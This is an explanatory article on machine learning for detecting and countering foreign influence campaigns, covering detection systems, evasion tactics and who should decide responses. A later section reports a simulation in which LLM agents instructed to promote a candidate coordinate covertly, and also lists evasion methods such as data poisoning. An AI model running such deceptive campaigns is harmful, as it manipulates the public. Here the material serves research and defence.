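# Machine learning against foreign influence campaigns, and who should set its strategic aims

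## Influence campaigns and the decisions involved in countering them

An influence campaign is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a population believes or does. States have long run such campaigns, and much of this activity is now on social media and on websites made to look like local news. Counter-influence is the work of detecting, explaining, exposing, blocking or answering someone else's campaign. The armed forces, intelligence services and civilian agencies that do it face far more posts, in more languages, than their staff can read. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people, can do some of the reading and now some of the replying. People who work on the problem disagree about how much of this work to give to machines, and about whether machines should ever help decide what the replies should achieve.

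### What counts as a campaign

Official definitions are based mainly on behaviour. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could harm a country's values, procedures or politics. It defines a campaign as a coherent set of FIMI incidents over some period with a single objective.

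At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026), Nicolas Roche, the secretary-general for defence and national security, described the four criteria France applies to suspected foreign influence campaigns. A foreign actor must be involved, the content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, its amplification must be inauthentic, massive and deliberate, and the attack must be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests. Roche gave little weight to the content criterion and called amplification and the gravity of the attack the essential ones.

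Falsehood is a poor test of whether a message belongs to an influence campaign. A pensioner who passes on a false rumour she believes is not running a campaign, but a hundred fake pensioners who pass on a true story may well be part of one, because they deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. *Cognitive defense of the Joint Force in a digitizing world* (Wright, 2021) summarises a narrower definition, the historian Thomas Rid's account of "active measures", the covert operations by which intelligence agencies try to shape an opponent's political decisions. In Rid's account, these always involve some disinformation, such as a forgery, so a campaign built only on true stories would qualify only if the tellers' false identities count as disinformation.

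Real people can also take part. Roche told the Assemblée nationale that influencers spread manipulated information both knowingly and unknowingly, and that some foreign operators have no political purpose and only want advertising money from clicks. Foreign states can also use genuine protests. This makes countermeasures difficult, because measures against a campaign may also affect citizens who hold the same opinion for their own reasons.

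Unlike influence campaigns, ordinary persuasion is open about its source. An ambassador who signs an article in a local newspaper is trying to change readers' minds, and they know on whose behalf. The distinction is less clear in practice because campaigns mix open and covert channels. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that EEAS mapped for 2025, 9.5% were official or state-controlled outlets and the rest were covert. The definition applies regardless of which side runs the campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, a manual of US doctrine, describes planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and finally their behaviour in the originator's favour. The United States renamed psychological operations "military information support operations" (MISO) in 2010, and the Department of War's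 *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older name with the same meaning. Much of the public doctrine still uses the term MISO.

Influence campaigns also differ from cyberattacks on machines, such as shutting down a power station, because they act on what people think. *Military Authorizations in a Connected World* (Albert, Thompson and Barth, 2020) divides hostile cyber activity short of war into espionage, threats to critical infrastructure and disinformation campaigns. One kind of activity can support another, as when a campaign uses stolen emails.

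### An invented case: the air base

Suppose a state keeps an air base in an allied country, and the host country's parliament must vote next year on renewing the lease. A rival state wants the base gone. Its operators set up 400 accounts that pose as local residents and a website that imitates a regional newspaper. They publish a forged memo according to which the base secretly stores nuclear weapons. They also push a true story about a fuel leak that polluted a stream near the base two years ago. An advertising agency pays a popular local video-maker to talk about the leak, and he does not know where the money comes from. Meanwhile, a residents' association that has opposed the base for a decade, and has no link to the rival, finds its petition shared more widely than ever.

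The setting is plausible. EEAS found that European armed forces were among the favoured targets in 2025, and Wright points out that troops abroad and their families are attractive audiences in their own right.

### The work in order

Countering an influence campaign consists of seven tasks: collect data, detect the campaign, attribute it, assess its effect, decide whether to respond, respond, and review. Each task depends on the ones before it, but in practice teams often return to earlier tasks.

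Collection means gathering posts, account details and website records, and its limits affect every later step. VIGINUM, the French agency that Roche oversees, could at first collect only from platforms with at least five million users. The government dropped that threshold in February 2026 because some operations start on much smaller sites. EEAS found 88% of its 2025 cases on X and cites easier access to data there as one reason, so the figure partly reflects where investigators could look.

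Detection means noticing that activity is organised. In the invented case, an analyst or a program notices that hundreds of seemingly unrelated accounts post the same links within minutes of each other. Both the analyst and the program can miss accounts that belong to the network, or flag residents who are merely angry.

Many cases go unattributed because it is hard to work out who is behind the activity. EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it analysed in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with networks linked to those two countries. Roche added that a state must be certain before it speaks publicly, and that a digital investigation can outlast the election it was meant to protect.

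Then somebody has to judge whether the campaign is having any effect. During the French municipal elections of 2026, VIGINUM detected at least four large operations, and Roche reported that hardly anyone saw them. His staff can measure visibility, but the election judge decides, on other evidence, whether an operation distorted the vote. In *AI in the age of distrust*, Lahmann (2024) argues that there is ample proof that Russia and China try to sway Western publics but very little that their efforts change what anyone does. He thinks this gap undermines most policy in the field, and he attributes it to governments misunderstanding persuasion rather than to the difficulty of the research. A message, he argues, is likely to influence people only if it connects with what they already believe. If that is right, the fuel leak should worry the base commander more than the forged memo, even though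 the memo is the outright lie.

Doing nothing is an option at the next step. Replying to a memo that 900 people have seen may bring it to the attention of 90,000, and Wright warns that over-reaction furthers the adversary's aims.

Those who do respond have options beyond counter-messages. Roche lists technical measures, court action, public communication, sanctions and strategic communication. In France, VIGINUM detects and characterises an operation, and the foreign ministry answers it, partly through its French Response account. The EEAS now wants to target the intermediaries and suppliers that campaigns depend on, to make campaigns more expensive to run.

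The last step is review, which compares the result with the aim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution in their manual that rival messages and unplanned events also influence an audience. If hostile posts about the base decrease after a reply, the reply may have worked, or an unrelated event, such as a football final, may have drawn people's attention away.

### The bodies that do it

Military commands handle campaigns that affect their operations, and they also run their own messaging. Intelligence services contribute secret sources, which matter most for attribution. Some countries have given part of the work to civilian agencies. VIGINUM, founded in 2021, uses only open sources, looks only at foreign actors, and answers to an ethics committee and the data-protection authority. Roche insisted that it is neither an intelligence service nor a "ministry of truth". The EEAS monitors campaigns for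 the EU and helps coordinate the response, but member states remain responsible for technical investigation within their borders. Responsibility is less settled in the United States, where several federal offices with this task closed in 2025. Albert and colleagues had already observed that most US agencies could claim some share of "informational power", and that the Pentagon had the technical means to lead but was limited by law and policy.

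Platforms act on their own services. Lahmann cites Meta, which removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. He sees a company policing its own product as different in kind from a state watching every platform at once. A state system would be better placed to catch a campaign spread over several sites, but would also see far more of what ordinary citizens say.

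### Aims, operations and tactics

Counter-influence decisions are made at three levels. Strategic aims are the political results the effort is meant to achieve (military texts call them ends). For example, the government must decide whether to keep the base whatever the consequences, or to give up the lease if keeping it would ruin good relations with the host country. A minister would normally decide this, perhaps with the whole cabinet.

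Operational decisions concern which campaigns to answer in pursuit of those aims, whom to address, when, and how. The regional commander might decide to answer the fuel-leak story, leave the memo alone, and speak to people living near the base instead of the whole country.

Tactical choices are the small ones. A message writer chooses the wording, photograph and timing of the post about the clean-up. An analyst makes the seemingly technical choice of which accounts to list as part of the network. If the analyst includes the residents' association, the commander and the minister will both make decisions on the false premise that lawful critics are instruments of a foreign power.

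In American doctrine, seniority is only a rough guide to whether a decision concerns aims or means. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, the Secretary of Defense (now the Secretary of War) approves each MISO programme, and commanders plan and carry it out. A programme contains objectives, but also target audiences, themes to stress and to avoid, means of dissemination, and attribution (how far the messages will reveal their source). The Secretary therefore approves many operational choices as well as the aims. The lowest level of command that the Secretary has authorised then approves each series of messages.

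Yadav (2021), in *Machines and Influence*, offers a grid for placing the machines. Sensing, in his terms, is extracting information and knowledge from the online environment, and shaping is generating or manipulating it there. Either can be strategic, which for him means long-running and tied to a plan for achieving political objectives, or tactical, which means short-term and improvised. Applied to the air base, the grid looks like this:

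| | Machine sensing | Machine shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Tracking over many months how opinion on the lease moves, and who is trying to move it | Planning and running a year of messages meant to win consent to the lease |
| Tactical | Flagging tonight's burst of posts about the fuel leak | Drafting and posting tonight's reply |

The grid leaves out political objectives and the operational level, and both omissions matter for the question of control. Because the objectives come from outside the grid, a machine could do the work in all four cells without any part in setting the aims. Yadav draws on a scheme that runs from policy through strategy and operations to tactics, but the grid has no operational row, so the commander's decision to answer the leak and ignore the memo has no obvious place in it.

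Yadav also turns the grid into a game between two rivals, each of whom either senses or does not. Sensing brings a benefit, and failing to sense while the rival does so brings a loss, so sensing is the better choice whatever the other side does. A further table adds shaping, but its signs are wrong because Yadav defines costs as negative numbers and then subtracts them. If the costs are read as positive amounts, a player who shapes never does worse than one who only senses, yet when both shape, each ends up worse off than if both had only sensed, as in an arms race. This result follows from the payoffs Yadav assumed, and he calls the tables highly simplistic, so they illustrate the worry about an arms race but are not evidence for it.

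### The machines, and the person in or on the loop

Three kinds of software come up often. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. For example, after training on thousands of accounts that investigators have marked as fake or genuine, it can label new accounts the same way, usually with a score. A large language model (LLM) learns from enormous amounts of text how words tend to follow one another. Lahmann explains that it writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can summarise what people near the base are saying, or draft an answer to them. An agentic system lets one or more LLMs plan and carry out several steps with little human instruction. It might search for posts about the leak, group the accounts behind them, draft and publish a reply, and revise the next one based on the reaction. The people who run influence campaigns can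 also build agentic systems.

There are two common ways to control such software. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so no reply about the fuel leak appears until an officer has agreed to it. With a human on the loop, the system publishes by itself while the officer watches and can step in. If the officer is busy or asleep, the second system still publishes every reply, while the first publishes none.

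CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns* describes Cyber Fortress, an exercise in Virginia on a simulated internet. The defending team used AI to translate articles, find patterns in the attackers' messages and produce quick replies, while human analysts supplied context and judgement. The article gives no figures for how well any of this worked. Lahmann describes proposals that go further, including a system that would detect campaigns, track them and write reports on its own, and LLMs that would send rebuttals to the campaigns' audiences through the channels the campaigns used.

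People hold four views on how far to use machine learning against foreign influence campaigns. Some critics think governments should confine such systems to narrow uses or not build them at all. Among those who favour wider use, the most cautious want machines to inform analysts and people to make the decisions. Others would let machines respond to campaigns themselves, within aims that people have set. A bolder proposal is that machines should help choose the aims.

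## How machine learning finds and maps a campaign

How much work to give machines depends partly on how well they do the early tasks, especially detection. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, built one of the more complete systems for these tasks, Reconnaissance of Influence Operations (RIO). MIT News' *Artificial intelligence system could help counter the spread of disinformation* traces it to 2014, when Steven Smith and his colleagues noticed odd activity among accounts that seemed to push pro-Russian narratives. They later collected data on the 2017 French presidential election as it happened. *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* (Smith, Kao and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole system and was published in a journal in January 2021.

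RIO is now dated. It ran on Twitter (now X) as the site was in 2017, and it analyzed posts by counting words. It is still a good place to start because the team published each step and enough numbers to assess how meaningful the headline accuracy is.

### RIO step by step

The team first chose keywords, accounts, languages, places and dates, and RIO collected the matching posts. For France, the keywords included #Macron and #LePen, and themes the team expected hostile actors to push, such as calls to abstain and unproven allegations against candidates. RIO collected 28.9 million tweets from about a million accounts over the 30 days before the vote on 7 May. A campaign that used none of the chosen terms would not have appeared in this data.

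In the second step, RIO used topic modelling to find narratives. The software groups words that tend to occur together. Each "topic" is only a weighted list of words, and a person has to decide what it means. The team first narrowed the material to the last days before the official media blackout, and to accounts that had interacted with non-French media sites pushing harmful stories. The software then produced 15 topics from the English posts and 30 from the French. Smith and colleagues read the lists and picked two, one in each language, about unsubstantiated claims that Emmanuel Macron held money offshore. His opponent Marine Le Pen had reportedly spread such allegations too, so many French voters had ordinary reasons to repeat them.

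A classifier then scores each account from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to known campaign accounts. The team had few known accounts to train it on. Twitter had published a list of 50,230 accounts that it tied to influence campaigns from 17 countries, but only 3,151 of them appeared in the team's data and had posted in English or French. To get more training examples, the team wrote rules of thumb about suspicious behaviour and profiles and used software to apply them to further accounts. The team deliberately left what an account was talking about out of the rules, hoping that the classifier would also work on future campaigns. The features that mattered most were behavioural, along with how often an account used languages other than English and French.

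In the fourth step, RIO draws the narrative network. Each account that posted on the chosen topic is a point, and each retweet links two points. The French network had 6,927 accounts and the English one had 1,897.

The last step estimates how much each account contributed to the spread. Counting an account's tweets or followers is a poor guide, because a busy account may be shouting into an empty room. Smith and colleagues instead ask how many tweets on the narrative everybody would have posted with account *j* as a source, and how many without it. In slightly simplified notation, the impact of *j* is

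$$\zeta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(\text{with } j) - Y_i(\text{without } j)\right]$$

where *N* is the number of accounts in the network and $Y_i$ is the number of tweets that account *i* posts on the narrative. Nobody can observe both versions of history, so the team fitted a statistical model to fill in the missing one. The model predicts an account's tweets from whether it is a source itself, how much of the narrative reached it through chains of retweets (with less effect at each further link), how popular it is and which community it belongs to. The community term is there because like-minded people often post the same things without having influenced each other.

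The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, operated a persona called @Pamela_Moore13. The persona posted only 10 tweets on the narrative in the English network, and none of its other statistics stood out. But Smith and colleagues estimate that its participation added 1.65 tweets per account, slightly more than that of the Russian broadcaster's account @RT_America, which had 386,000 followers. An anonymised account with 12 tweets and a more central position in the network had an estimated effect of 0.41 tweets per account. These estimates come from a model rather than an experiment, so their accuracy depends on how well the model explains why people tweet. They also measure only the number of tweets, so they don't show whether anybody changed their mind.

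A high impact score alone does not show that an account belongs to a campaign. News agencies such as AP and Reuters scored high because they had reported on the allegations. RIO therefore uses both scores to flag accounts that resemble known campaign accounts and have a large estimated impact. According to MIT News, it can also help users forecast how a countermeasure would affect a campaign, presumably by the same subtraction.

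### What 96% precision is worth

RIO's headline scores are 96% precision and 79% recall. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are campaign accounts, and recall is the share of campaign accounts that the system flags. The 96% comes from a test on labelled accounts, in which the team trained the classifier on nine tenths of them and checked it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. MIT News gives the figure straight after describing the French data, which wrongly suggests that RIO was right about 96% of the accounts it flagged there.

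Twitter had confirmed which accounts belonged to known campaigns. The accounts labeled innocent were mainly 15,000 drawn at random, which Smith and colleagues call "presumptively false", meaning that they were assumed not to belong to a campaign but nobody had checked.

The team also compared RIO with Botometer and Bot Sentinel, two public tools for spotting automated accounts. Twitter had already suspended the known campaign accounts, so those tools could no longer examine them, and the team used political opinion as a proxy for campaign membership. An algorithm had split the French network into five communities, of which three promoted the allegations against Macron, one supported him and one favoured abstention. For this comparison, the team counted every account in the three anti-Macron communities as a campaign account. These made up 63% of the accounts, so a tool that picked at random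 would have scored 63% precision. The two bot detectors did no better than that, while RIO scored 82 to 85%.

RIO did beat chance by about 20 points, but the test mostly measures whether it can tell people who spread the allegations from people who did not. The team was also inconsistent about abstention. It treated calls for abstention as a hostile theme when collecting its data, but counted the pro-abstention community as innocent in the test.

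RIO also flags real people. It gave high scores to the accounts of an American who had helped to spread the #MacronLeaks hashtag and of a writer for the Russian outlet Sputnik. Smith and colleagues report these results and consider them useful, since such people do spread the narrative. The results may be useful to a platform that wants to understand how the narrative spreads, but an intelligence service that wants a list of foreign operatives can't rely on the score alone, because it doesn't distinguish operatives from enthusiasts.

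The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. With 3,151 campaign accounts and 15,000 others, RIO's scores imply about 2,489 correct flags and 104 false ones, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.7%. Even a rate that low matters on Twitter, which had 330 million monthly users but only 50,230 known campaign accounts. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to that whole population, and then to the French narrative network alone.

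| | Labelled accounts | All of Twitter | French narrative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 3,151 | 50,230 | 693 (assumed: 10%) |
| Other accounts | 15,000 | about 330 million | 6,234 |
| Correct flags | 2,489 | about 40,000 | 547 |
| False flags | 104 | about 2.3 million | 43 |
| Precision | 96% | under 2% | about 93% |

The figures in the last two columns are calculated, not measured, and the 10% is an assumption chosen for illustration. The classifier is the same in all three columns. Applied to the whole site, it would flag about 57 innocent users for every campaign account it found. If analysts first narrow the search to people spreading one suspicious story, most of the accounts it flags could be campaign accounts. Much of the reliability that seems to come from the classifier's accuracy therefore comes from RIO's order of work, in which people pick the narrative before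 anyone acts on the scores.

Even the 93% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.7% inside the narrative network, where ordinary users discuss the same story as the campaign accounts and often agree with them. RIO's comparison with the bot detectors allows a rough check. With 63% of accounts counted as true, a precision of 82 to 85% at 80% recall corresponds to false alarms on 24 to 30% of the remaining accounts. If those rates held in a network with a 10% campaign share, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of RIO's true precision either, because it depends on the same flawed stand-in, and the published tests leave a wide range of values possible.

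### Groups that act together

An account in a well-run campaign may look normal on its own, but similarities between accounts can still reveal the campaign, as with the 400 fake residents near the air base who post the same links. Coordination detection looks for these similarities and can start without examples of known campaign accounts.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply a common version of the method to 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, mostly from October to December 2023. (The data came from a challenge set by INCAS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.) They first list the accounts each account retweeted and the hashtags, links, words and images it shared. They drop any item that fewer than five accounts used, and any account with too little activity to compare. Then they calculate how similar each pair of accounts is for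 each of the five types of item. Rare items get more weight than common ones, so two accounts that keep posting the same obscure link are rated as much more similar than two that both use #Gaza.

A threshold then turns these similarities into a network. Elmas and colleagues kept only the top 0.001% of scores for each type of similarity, linked the accounts in each remaining pair, and merged the five resulting networks. Accounts that remained connected formed a group. The 11 groups they found contained 541 accounts in total and relied on simple techniques such as mass retweeting and copying text.

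Matching images takes an extra step, because people crop and recolour them. The team used a model that converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers, and tested it on 618 pairs they had labelled by hand. At the cautious setting they chose, 98% of the matches were right, but the model found only 64% of the exact duplicates. It would miss slightly edited pictures even more often.

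Timing adds further evidence. Many systems count two actions as synchronised if they fall within a fixed window, such as ten minutes, which investigators have to guess in advance. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, instead give a shared action gradually less weight as the time between the accounts' posts grows. They also build on a formula devised for scientific co-authorship, in which a joint paper counts for less the more authors it has. A link posted by only two accounts is therefore stronger evidence of coordination than a hashtag used by 10,000. They keep hashtags, links and reposts in separate layers so that a group cannot hide its link-sharing by adding random likes.

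They report that the method outperforms earlier ones. A later paper with the same first author, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), gives F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high, for 20 methods on 26 known campaigns. But the best median score there was 0.39, for an older method that looks for synchronised hashtags, and the time-aware method scored 0.34 when it used reposts. On a typical campaign, even the best of these methods either missed much of the network or included many outsiders.

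### When a group is too faint to find

A weakness of all these methods is that they return results even when nobody coordinated. For example, a rule that keeps the top one in 100,000 scores will keep some in any data set. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä therefore ask when a coordinated group is detectable at all.

For each pair of accounts that share items, the team first measures how close together in time the two acted and compares this with many randomised versions of the same activity. This gives a p-value *p*, the probability of timing at least this close if the accounts were independent. The team converts it into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages zero for independent accounts and rises as the timing gets more suspicious. The scores go into a large table with a row and a column for every account. A coordinated group's raised scores would form a square block if its rows and columns were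 next to each other, but they are scattered among all the others. To find such hidden blocks, the team adapts results from mathematicians, who have studied the problem for years.

Three numbers decide the outcome. They are the population *n*, the size of the group *k*, and the average score inside the group, μ, which the paper calls signal strength. For groups that are small beside the population, detection is impossible when μ is below the first of these boundaries, and easy when it is above the second:

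$$\mu_{\text{impossible}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}} \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{easy}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

"Impossible" means that, below the first boundary, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to at least 0.34 for any possible test. The zone between the boundaries is "hard" because the known fast methods fail there. Checking every possible group might reveal the block, but there are far too many groups for any computer to check.

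In the air base example, suppose 100,000 accounts are discussing the lease and the rival runs 400 of them. Under the formulas, detection is impossible below a signal of about 0.17 and easy above about 0.79. A signal of 0.79 corresponds to a typical p-value of around 0.17 between members of the group, against 0.37 for independent accounts, so even loose synchrony is enough to reveal a group of this size. With 40 accounts, detection becomes easy only above about 8.1, where typical pairs are so closely timed that chance would produce the same closeness only once in 9,000 cases. Small, patient groups are therefore much harder to detect this way than large ones.

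Combining several kinds of shared activity can make a campaign easier to detect. In theory, adding up *M* independent kinds with equal signal multiplies every boundary by $1/\sqrt{M}$, so four kinds halve the signal needed. The gain was smaller in the 26 real campaigns, where most pairs of accounts shared only one or two kinds of activity and different parts of a campaign used different kinds. Every campaign that was easy to detect in the pooled data was already easy to detect from a single kind of activity.

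The mathematical results hold only under certain assumptions, including a single uniform group and independent scores. Part of the boundary for fast methods also rests on an unproven conjecture in computer science. In practice, the most important difficulty is deciding what counts as chance. People may act together because they wake up at the same hours or because a post has gone viral. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tried four definitions of chance, each of which attributed different patterns to chance. When they applied these definitions to seven kinds of activity in the 26 campaigns, the share of cases in the easy zone ranged from 36% to 84% depending on the definition.

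The team's own best method did match the theory, with a median F1 between 0.39 and 0.48 in the cases classed as easy and at most 0.04 in the others. But the team gave it an advantage by telling it how many accounts to look for, which no investigator knows in advance.

In nearly every case, the software found a cluster of accounts denser than chance would produce, whether or not that cluster was the campaign. Analysts therefore can't treat a dense cluster on a network diagram as proof of a campaign. When the team pooled all seven kinds of activity, the median share of true campaign accounts in the returned group was between 4 and 22%, depending on how the team defined chance.

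The tools recovered the known campaigns best when they used the crudest definitions of chance, which ignore daily habits and viral posts. The team suspects that the labelled accounts make little effort to blend in, perhaps because platforms catch the careless ones and the others never enter the data. The way researchers sampled the comparison accounts may also explain the result. Either way, scores on past campaigns probably overstate how well the tools work.

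### Judging accounts by what they do

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) returns to single accounts and models each user as someone who repeatedly faces a situation and picks an action, without using the account's words or contacts. On the forum site Reddit, the situation includes the responses the user has recently received, and the actions include starting a thread, commenting on one and replying to somebody. A user's "policy" is the probability that they take each action in each situation. For example, someone who replies when addressed has a different policy from someone who starts thread after thread without returning to any of them.

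The team estimated these policies in three ways. The simplest method counts how often a user took each action in each situation. The second trains a model to imitate the user until another program cannot reliably distinguish their actions, and the third infers which goals would explain the user's behaviour. The team then trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish the policies of 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency from those of roughly 12,000 ordinary users, using data from 2015 to 2018.

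The imitation method reached a macro-F1 of 94.9%, against 91.2% for a classifier that read the users' text. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for campaign accounts and ordinary users, so a high score for ordinary users can mask a lower one for campaign accounts. If ordinary users made up over 99% of the test, as they did of the data, their score would be close to perfect. The averages would then imply an F1 for campaign accounts of about 90% with the imitation method and about 82% with the text classifier. In that case, both methods make more errors than the published figures suggest, and behaviour has a larger advantage over text.

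Simple counting's greater advantage is speed. After only three actions by a user, it scored 91.4%, while the text classifier scored 74.2%. The campaign accounts tended to begin by opening several threads in quick succession, which newcomers rarely do. They were also about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute.

Schneider and colleagues then corrupted the data by swapping some actions for random ones. Simple counting lost one point when they replaced a tenth of the actions, and it held up better than the more elaborate methods. An operator who studied real users and copied their habits would be a much harder test than random errors, and there is a hint of this in the data. The 99 accounts fell into three clusters, and the smallest, with 18 accounts, behaved much like ordinary users, although they still started many more threads. All of these results come from one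 organisation's activity on one site, years before operators had LLMs.

### Reading narratives with language models

RIO's topic model counted words, so two posts that made the same claim in different words could end up in different topics. Smith and colleagues noted that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, could group posts by meaning instead, but they did not test this. The usual method turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then groups the lists. An LLM can then describe each group in a sentence. For the air base, it might report that one set of posts claims the base stores nuclear weapons and another complains about the stream, even if the posts are in three languages. Analysts would then not have to guess a theme from a list of words.

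A fluent summary can still mislead, and a post's tone is a poor guide to whether it is true. Elmas and colleagues examined 191 widely amplified posts from the coordinated groups they studied and judged 12 misleading, all from three of the 11 groups. Misleading claims, toxic language and emotional tone were uncorrelated with each other. A system that flagged the angriest posts would have missed many of the misleading ones and flagged many sincerely angry ones, so a person or another system has to check the claims themselves.

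### Evasion, and accounts run by language models

Campaign operators adapt to whatever investigators measure. They can reword their messages, stagger their posts, hide incriminating activity among irrelevant activity, take over old accounts with an innocent history, delete posts once they have had their effect, or move to sites that share less data. Some may try data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the data used to train a detector. Most of these measures have drawbacks for the operator. Accounts that never post together cannot easily push a hashtag into the trending list, and a network that spends most of its time on irrelevant activity has less time for its message. Detection can therefore be useful even if it only makes a campaign smaller and slower.

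LLMs reduce some of this effort. Copied text used to be one of the surest signs of a campaign because writing 400 different versions of a post took 400 times the work. A language model can now write them in minutes. Schneider and colleagues therefore consider content-based methods increasingly brittle.

It is less clear that automated accounts will hide their coordination. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 users, all run by the same LLM. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the candidate. In the first of three arrangements, the campaign agents had only the common goal. In the second, their instructions also named their teammates. In the third, they met at regular intervals to propose strategies,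 which a separate program merged into a joint plan.

Telling the campaign agents who their teammates were increased their coordination nearly as much as having them plan together too. The share of their reposts that went to each other rose from 82% in the first arrangement to 96% in the second, and joint planning brought no further increase (94%). The density of links inside the group rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in both the second and third arrangements. Planning did help on some other measures. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign message an average of 0.75 times in the first arrangement, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. No person told the agents how to coordinate, and the strategies they settled on, such as boosting each other's successful posts, resemble those of human-run campaigns.

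Orlando and colleagues expect automation to make campaigns harder to detect, but their simulated agents left the traces that current detectors look for. The agents' posts had a similarity of about 0.9, against roughly 0.6 for ordinary agents, and their reposts overlapped about three times as much. The simulation did not test whether agents could hide these traces, which a capable operator would presumably tell them to do. It was also small, with one model and three runs of each arrangement. Its "public" consisted of LLMs too, so the repost figures are weak evidence of how people would react.

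The first arrangement may be the most troubling for an investigator. Agents that did not know of each other still produced text with a similarity of 0.89, because the same model was following the same instructions. Unconnected people who ask the same chatbot to help them object to an air base could look coordinated for the same reason.

### Coordination and the hand of a foreign state

The tools described so far do little to show who is behind a campaign. RIO's classifier measures how closely an account resembles those that Twitter had already tied to campaigns. It relies on Twitter's conclusions about those accounts and cannot identify who runs a new campaign. Coordination detection shows at best that accounts act together, which unions, churches, fan clubs and protest movements do openly.

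Most of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues found in the war data were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Messages differed from group to group, and the researchers saw no sign of central control. They also describe an earlier investigation of more than 25 accounts, many of them claiming to be in India, that posted identical falsehoods about the war and switched between the Israeli and Palestinian sides. Those posts were plainly coordinated, but a desire for attention explains them at least as well as any government's foreign policy does.

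Claims that states coordinate with one another need even more care. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues that re-examined earlier suggestions of such coordination and found no statistical evidence of it after adding ordinary accounts for comparison. The earlier pattern was apparently no stronger than what unconnected users produce by reacting to the same events.

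Clues about a campaign's origin can also be ambiguous. The campaign accounts on Reddit were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, early morning in the United States, and Schneider and colleagues read this as an effort to shape the day's discussion there. The same hours are mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the Internet Research Agency had its offices, so the peak may also reflect when its staff were at work. Investigators already knew who ran these accounts. Without that knowledge, the schedule would be consistent with anyone who keeps office hours in that part of the world, or with someone elsewhere who wants Americans to believe the accounts are run from there.

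In the invented case, a good coordination detector would probably find the rival's 400 accounts. It might also put the residents' association in the same cluster, because its members share the same links about the leak and some of the fake accounts repost their petition. To separate the two, investigators would need a different kind of evidence, such as who registered the imitation newspaper's website, who paid the advertising agency, or the platform's login records.

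## The view that machines should inform analysts and people should decide

The most cautious supporters of machine learning in this field want a person to decide what to do when a detector groups the residents' association with the rival's 400 accounts. In their view, software should find campaigns and help with sensemaking, which means working out from scattered messages who is behind a campaign, what they want and how audiences react. It should not choose or deliver the response.

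### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

The best argument for limiting machines to informing analysts comes from an essay about war in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes classifying an account as well as forecasting. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Action carries out the choice and produces new data for the next decision.

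In the air base case, the data are the posts, the account details and the registration record of the imitation newspaper. Prediction means estimating what these leave out, such as the probability that the rival runs a given account or the number of people who will have seen the fuel-leak story by Friday. Judgement means deciding how bad it would be for the embassy to wrongly accuse local residents, compared with leaving the rival's network alone. The action might be a press conference, a complaint to the platform or silence.

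A small calculation shows why a better classifier can't take over the judgement. Suppose software gives a probability *p* that the rival runs a certain cluster of accounts. Let *B* be the benefit of exposing the cluster if the rival does run it, and *C* the harm of exposing it if its members turn out to be residents. Exposure is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

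An officer who thinks the harm of a false accusation equals the benefit of a correct one should go public at any probability above 50%, while one who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit should wait for 90%. At a score of 80%, the first officer goes public and the second keeps quiet, and neither has made a mistake. More training data would make *p* more accurate, but the ratio of *C* to *B* depends on how much the government values its standing with the people who live near the base.

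Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from economics that when a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so organisations will make more of them, and somebody must judge what is at stake in each one. An office that used to examine five suspicious clusters a month and now receives 200 must make 200 decisions about whom to name. Good data also become more valuable, because predictions from manipulated data are useless or harmful.

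Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an important exception. If people can state in advance exactly when an action is right, a machine can apply that one judgement to many cases. The ministry might decide, for example, to complain to the hosting company of any website that copies the regional newspaper's logo. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while diabetes or depression calls for a decision about the particular patient.

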